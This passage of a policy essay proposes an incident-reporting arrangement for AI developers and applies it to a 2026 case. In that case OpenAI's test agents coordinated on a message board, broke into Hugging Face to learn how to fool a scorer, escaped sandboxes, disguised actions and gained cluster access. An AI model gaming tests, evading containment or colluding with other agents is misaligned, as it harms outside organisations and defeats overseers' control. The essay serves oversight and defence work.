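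If OpenAI had warned Anthropic on 27 June and Anthropic had worked as fast as it later did, it would have found any past incidents by 30 June, more than three weeks sooner. But Anthropic was responding to a sensational public admission. A dry note about network scanning might not have persuaded anyone to stop testing, since OpenAI's own staff saw no need to.

The Meta case suggests that a warning could also pass through a testing company that both developers use. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported on 5 August that a configuration error had given a Meta model internet access. In a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the error to Irregular, an independent testing company. Irregular had also run the tests in Anthropic's three incidents, and Anthropic had notified it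 on 27 July.

A supplier that works for several developers can notice a weakness they share before any of them does. Its contracts determine whether it may tell them, as they do for the company that hosts the bank's servers. The public accounts do not establish whether Irregular warned Meta, or whether a warning could have come in time to help prevent Meta's breach.

In July, OpenAI said that its agents had been looking for the answers to a test, but developers had to wait until August for the most useful explanation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI first gave a detailed public timeline in a conference talk on 5 August, ten weeks after its staff had seen the first signs of the incident.

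### What the outside investigators added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, corrected the explanation of the agents' motive. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed that an automated scorer would reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

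The correction matters to other developers because it changes what they should look for. The July explanation suggests that they should hide their test answers better, but METR's findings suggest that they should also look for tasks agents can't solve honestly and for shared services through which agents can talk to each other. OpenAI's own analysis is consistent with METR's findings. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

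OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They spent six days on its premises and looked at events between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. OpenAI's own response was outside their scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and wrote that the report noted any removal important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators had influenced how it drafted the report. That concern is understandable for a group that depends on invitations, and it is a reason to give a response team access by contract instead.

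### An illustrative arrangement

Proposals for better reporting predate the breach. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt and co-authors proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, so that developers could manage risks better and policymakers could write better-targeted rules. In 2026, an AI security agenda called for a dedicated coordination body.

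The arrangement below is a hypothetical version of such a body. It combines the rules from the earlier sections to test them against a real case.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| The team | Its staff work for no developer, and people from outside the industry appoint its head |
| Threshold | A developer reports within 24 hours if an agent reaches a system it was not meant to reach, or if only luck or an unrelated measure stopped it |
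| Quick warning | The team sends members a short, provisional warning without names, normally within a day |
| Detailed report | The developer explains the cause to the team within 14 days, and the team passes on what others need |
| Consent | The developer and any victim each decide whether others may learn their identity, subject to the override and the public account |
| Victims | The developer must tell any organisation its agents have entered, at once |
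| Named recipients | Two people at each developer, one from security and one who studies model behaviour |
| Override | The head may name a developer to someone who needs the name for protection, after giving written reasons and 24 hours to reply, or less during an attack |
| Public account | If agents entered an outsider's systems, the developer publishes an account within 30 days |
| Lesson | After 90 days, the team publishes what others can learn, without names |

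The threshold depends on what the agent did, as in SAFE's draft rules. Nobody has to establish first that a model deceived its developer, which was the difficulty with California's law. A developer would just count the attempts that a safeguard blocked as designed and send the team the total each quarter.

The quick warning has to be provisional because early accounts are often wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July and later corrected its description of how long the attack had lasted and which datasets it had involved. On 30 July, Hugging Face also corrected what it had said about third parties. A team that waited for such corrections would send its warnings weeks late. It should instead number its warnings and send each correction to everyone who received the original.

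The override resembles CERT-EU's but is stricter because the recipient must need the name. Telling a victim is a separate duty that requires nobody's consent.

### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

Suppose OpenAI had belonged to this arrangement and had reported when it opened a formal security incident on 5 July. This is realistic, because OpenAI notified JFrog the next day. Suppose also that Hugging Face could report as a victim and that, when it published its notice, its evidence already included the address of OpenAI's server.

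| Date | Step | OpenAI knows | Other developers know | Hugging Face knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI sends the team a short report | Agents took control of an internal service | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 July | The team sends a quick warning | The same | It happened to an unnamed developer, and which checks to run | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports, and the team circulates traces of the intruder | Which traces to look for | The same | How the intruder behaved |
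| 17 July | OpenAI finds a match and tells Hugging Face | Its agents did it | A member has found the source | OpenAI's agents did it |
| 31 July | OpenAI's detailed report is due | The cause, as far as it can tell | The cause and possible remedies | What the agents took |
| 16 August | OpenAI's public account is due | The same | That it was OpenAI | The same |
| 4 October | The team publishes the lesson | What other developers found in their own tests | The same | The same |

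The team would know OpenAI's identity from 6 July, and the public would know about the intrusion from 16 July because Hugging Face chose to announce it.

The quick warning would reach other developers on 7 July, two weeks before OpenAI's admission on 21 July. However, it would be weaker than the admission, because OpenAI's leaders did not yet know about the message board. An analyst on the team could improve the warning by asking OpenAI whether the same tests had set off earlier alerts. The answer might include the alert of 27 June, whose investigators had noticed the message board.

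OpenAI and Hugging Face could also have found the connection three days earlier, on 17 July. The agents were still active inside OpenAI's network then, and they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. An earlier match might have let OpenAI stop them before that. A match that early is the most optimistic part of the timetable, because it is not public when Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's address in its evidence.

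The arrangement would probably not have prevented the breach itself. Hugging Face would not have received the 7 July warning, and the team could not have stopped OpenAI from restarting its tests that day. OpenAI might have postponed the tests if the analyst's question had revealed the earlier signs, but it might also have decided that rebuilding the service was enough.

If OpenAI had refused to let the team name it on 17 July, the head would have had little reason to override the refusal for Google or Anthropic, since they could check their own tests without knowing whose agents had escaped. The head would have had more reason to do so for the owners of other online services. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it was notifying service owners directly. Under the arrangement, those owners would count as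 victims, so OpenAI would have to tell them whether or not it wanted to. The override would matter for a company that had found similar traces in its logs and might need OpenAI's name to find out whether it was a victim.

### A near miss with no victim

Suppose instead that an agent escapes a sealed test and reaches the internet for an hour. It doesn't enter anyone's systems, and an engineer notices only because she is checking the network traffic for another reason. The escape meets the threshold, but there is no victim to complain about it.

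| Day | The developer | The team | Other developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports the escape | Knows who and what | Know nothing | Knows nothing |
| 3 | Has checked the draft warning for identifying details | Sends the warning | Know which checks to run | Knows nothing |
| 14 | Explains the cause | Generalises the explanation | Know the cause, but not the source | Knows nothing |
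| 90 | Remains unnamed | Publishes the lesson | Know how common the problem is | Knows the lesson |

The warning goes out two days after the report, one day later than in the Hugging Face timetable, because the developer needs time to check the draft. No attack is in progress, so the delay does little harm. When the developer joined, it agreed that it could ask for changes to the wording but couldn't stop the warning.

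The developer has more to lose by disclosing the near miss than it would after a breach like Hugging Face's, because the near miss is less likely to come out if it stays silent. Suppose exposure would mean a loss of 10 units. After the breach, the chance that the truth comes out anyway might be 80%, so the expected loss from silence is 8. After the near miss, the chance might be 5%, so the expected loss is only 0.5.

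Suppose the developer reports the near miss and the team gives its name to two people at each of five other developers. If each of the ten has a 1% chance of leaking the name, the chance of a leak is nearly 10% and the developer's expected loss from reporting is almost 1, so it will stay silent. If only three members of the team know the name, the chance of a leak falls to about 3% and the expected loss to 0.3, so the developer will report. The figures are invented and leave out the chance that a competitor guesses the source, but they show why the other developers should receive the lesson without the name.

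The arrangement should rule out the override for near misses. If an agent attacked no one, no one needs its developer's name to protect themselves, and even an unused override can deter reports.

Anthropic's disclosures show that a developer may report incidents without pressure from a victim. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents and published its account three days later. But OpenAI had already taken the risk of disclosing first, and Anthropic could point out that its own models had not broken out through a previously unknown flaw. A developer that finds a near miss when no other developer has recently disclosed an incident cannot make that kind of comparison.

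### How AI incidents differ from ordinary ones

In the bank's case, the reporting organisation is also the victim, but OpenAI reported a breach that its own agents had caused. A rule that gave the reporter full control would therefore let the party responsible decide what the victim may say. The arrangement gives OpenAI no right to silence Hugging Face, which can release its own evidence even if readers can infer from it whose agents attacked.

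The evidence may contain trade secrets. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. It also removed figures and some information about how it had trained the main model. A competitor might learn from such material how to train a more persistent agent. The team's analysts should therefore read the full records on the developer's premises, as METR's investigators did, and take away only what others need for their own checks.

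The agents may also have tampered with the evidence. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained actions that agents had disguised, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to read most of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A response team would do better to check one developer's records with another developer's model, if the first developer allowed it.

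An ordinary software flaw usually has a patch, and secrecy can end once most users have installed it. Within two days, OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had taken over, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to reach the internet and talk to each other. The cause lay partly in the model. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

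OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July and delayed other training runs. A month later, it was still pausing some work and had postponed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because retraining may take months and may not fully succeed, a warning often has to recommend restrictions, such as cutting off a shared service, instead of a repair. The arrangement also sets a date for publishing the lesson, because the team can't wait for a patch.

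Finally, a good description of the incident could help someone repeat it. Hugging Face's account included lines of code and OpenAI's did not, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Ordinary security reports carry the same risk, but AI agents may also read reports about AI incidents. OpenAI's agents found the research paper about their test online and planned their cheating around it. Future agents could do the same with a published account of how a monitor caught earlier ones. The team should therefore tell the public what went wrong, but share the details of how it was detected only with the named recipients.

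### Too few developers to hide in

With six members, each recipient of a warning that doesn't name its source knows it came from one of the other five, and an unusual detail may reveal which one. The team can make the source harder to identify by also accepting reports from testing companies, government testers and hosting companies. If Irregular could report, a warning about a badly configured test might have come from Irregular or any of its clients.

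This helps with failures that several developers could have had, but not with those that depend on one developer's unusual methods, such as training a model to be exceptionally persistent. The objection therefore still applies to the most distinctive near misses, and the team should tell developers so before they report. The objection matters much less after a breach like Hugging Face's, because the developer has to identify itself anyway.

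### Members judging themselves

The developer is the first to decide whether an event meets the threshold, and it may honestly get this wrong. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked at the evidence and let the test continue. A threshold based on what the agent did leaves less room for such judgments. Victims, testing companies and the developer's employees can report independently, and the team can later check the developer's reports against its logs.

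OpenAI is developing its own triggers that would require staff to escalate certain behaviour, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. If developers used the team's threshold as one of these triggers, the employee who saw the first sign would not have to decide whether it was important. That might have helped in late May, when one team's observation did not reach the people who later needed it.

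These rules do not reveal an incident that the developer has missed. Anthropic did not discover its April incident until July, and the victims it reached had not noticed anything either. A member that never looks for incidents can comply with every reporting rule and still have nothing to report. To address this objection, the arrangement would need to require regular reviews of test records, which would be expensive, and somebody outside the developer would have to check a sample.

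### Leaving out open-weight and Chinese developers

An arrangement among a few American companies would leave out other developers that face the same problem. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The breach also showed that these developers can help with an investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers.

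Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could join on the same terms as everyone else, since their tests can go wrong in the same way. But they can't withdraw a model after publishing it, so they would benefit most from warnings that arrive before a release.

Chinese developers are harder to include. Microsoft restricted what it gave to companies that must report software flaws to their governments, and a response team would have similar reasons for caution. American members would also worry about export controls. The team could send quick warnings to any developer that runs such tests and give detailed reports only to those that can legally keep them confidential. A quick warning contains little that would help an attacker, and an escaped Chinese agent could break into an American company as easily as OpenAI's agents did.

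This answers the objection for warnings and published lessons, but not for detailed reports. Chinese developers would get less from the arrangement than American ones, so they would probably report less to it. The team could still know nothing about a serious failure in China until a victim found it.

### Private sharing as an excuse for public silence

The public has good reason to worry that a developer could tell the response team about an incident and then answer every journalist by saying that the proper body was dealing with it. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's admission, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and co-founder John Schulman were asking for far more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and published it almost five weeks later.

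Public disclosure also did more than private sharing is known to have done. OpenAI's public admission led Anthropic to review its tests. By 27 July, a group of corporate security chiefs had produced the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), and hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed it. A confidential warning to twelve named people at six developers would not have reached any of their companies.

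The arrangement deals with this by setting a 30-day limit for the public account and leaving every legal duty to report in place. OpenAI admitted responsibility one day after finding the connection, and a rule that encouraged it to wait until August would have made things worse. The team should therefore ask the developer for a brief public statement as soon as it has told the victims, and allow up to 30 days for the fuller account.

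The objection still applies to near misses, because the arrangement deliberately lets the developer remain unnamed. The public would have to accept less information about each event in return for hearing about events that would otherwise stay secret. The team could make this easier to accept by publishing quarterly counts of the near misses developers had reported and the detailed reports that were overdue. People would then know, for example, that agents had escaped from sealed tests four times since the spring, but not whose agents they were.
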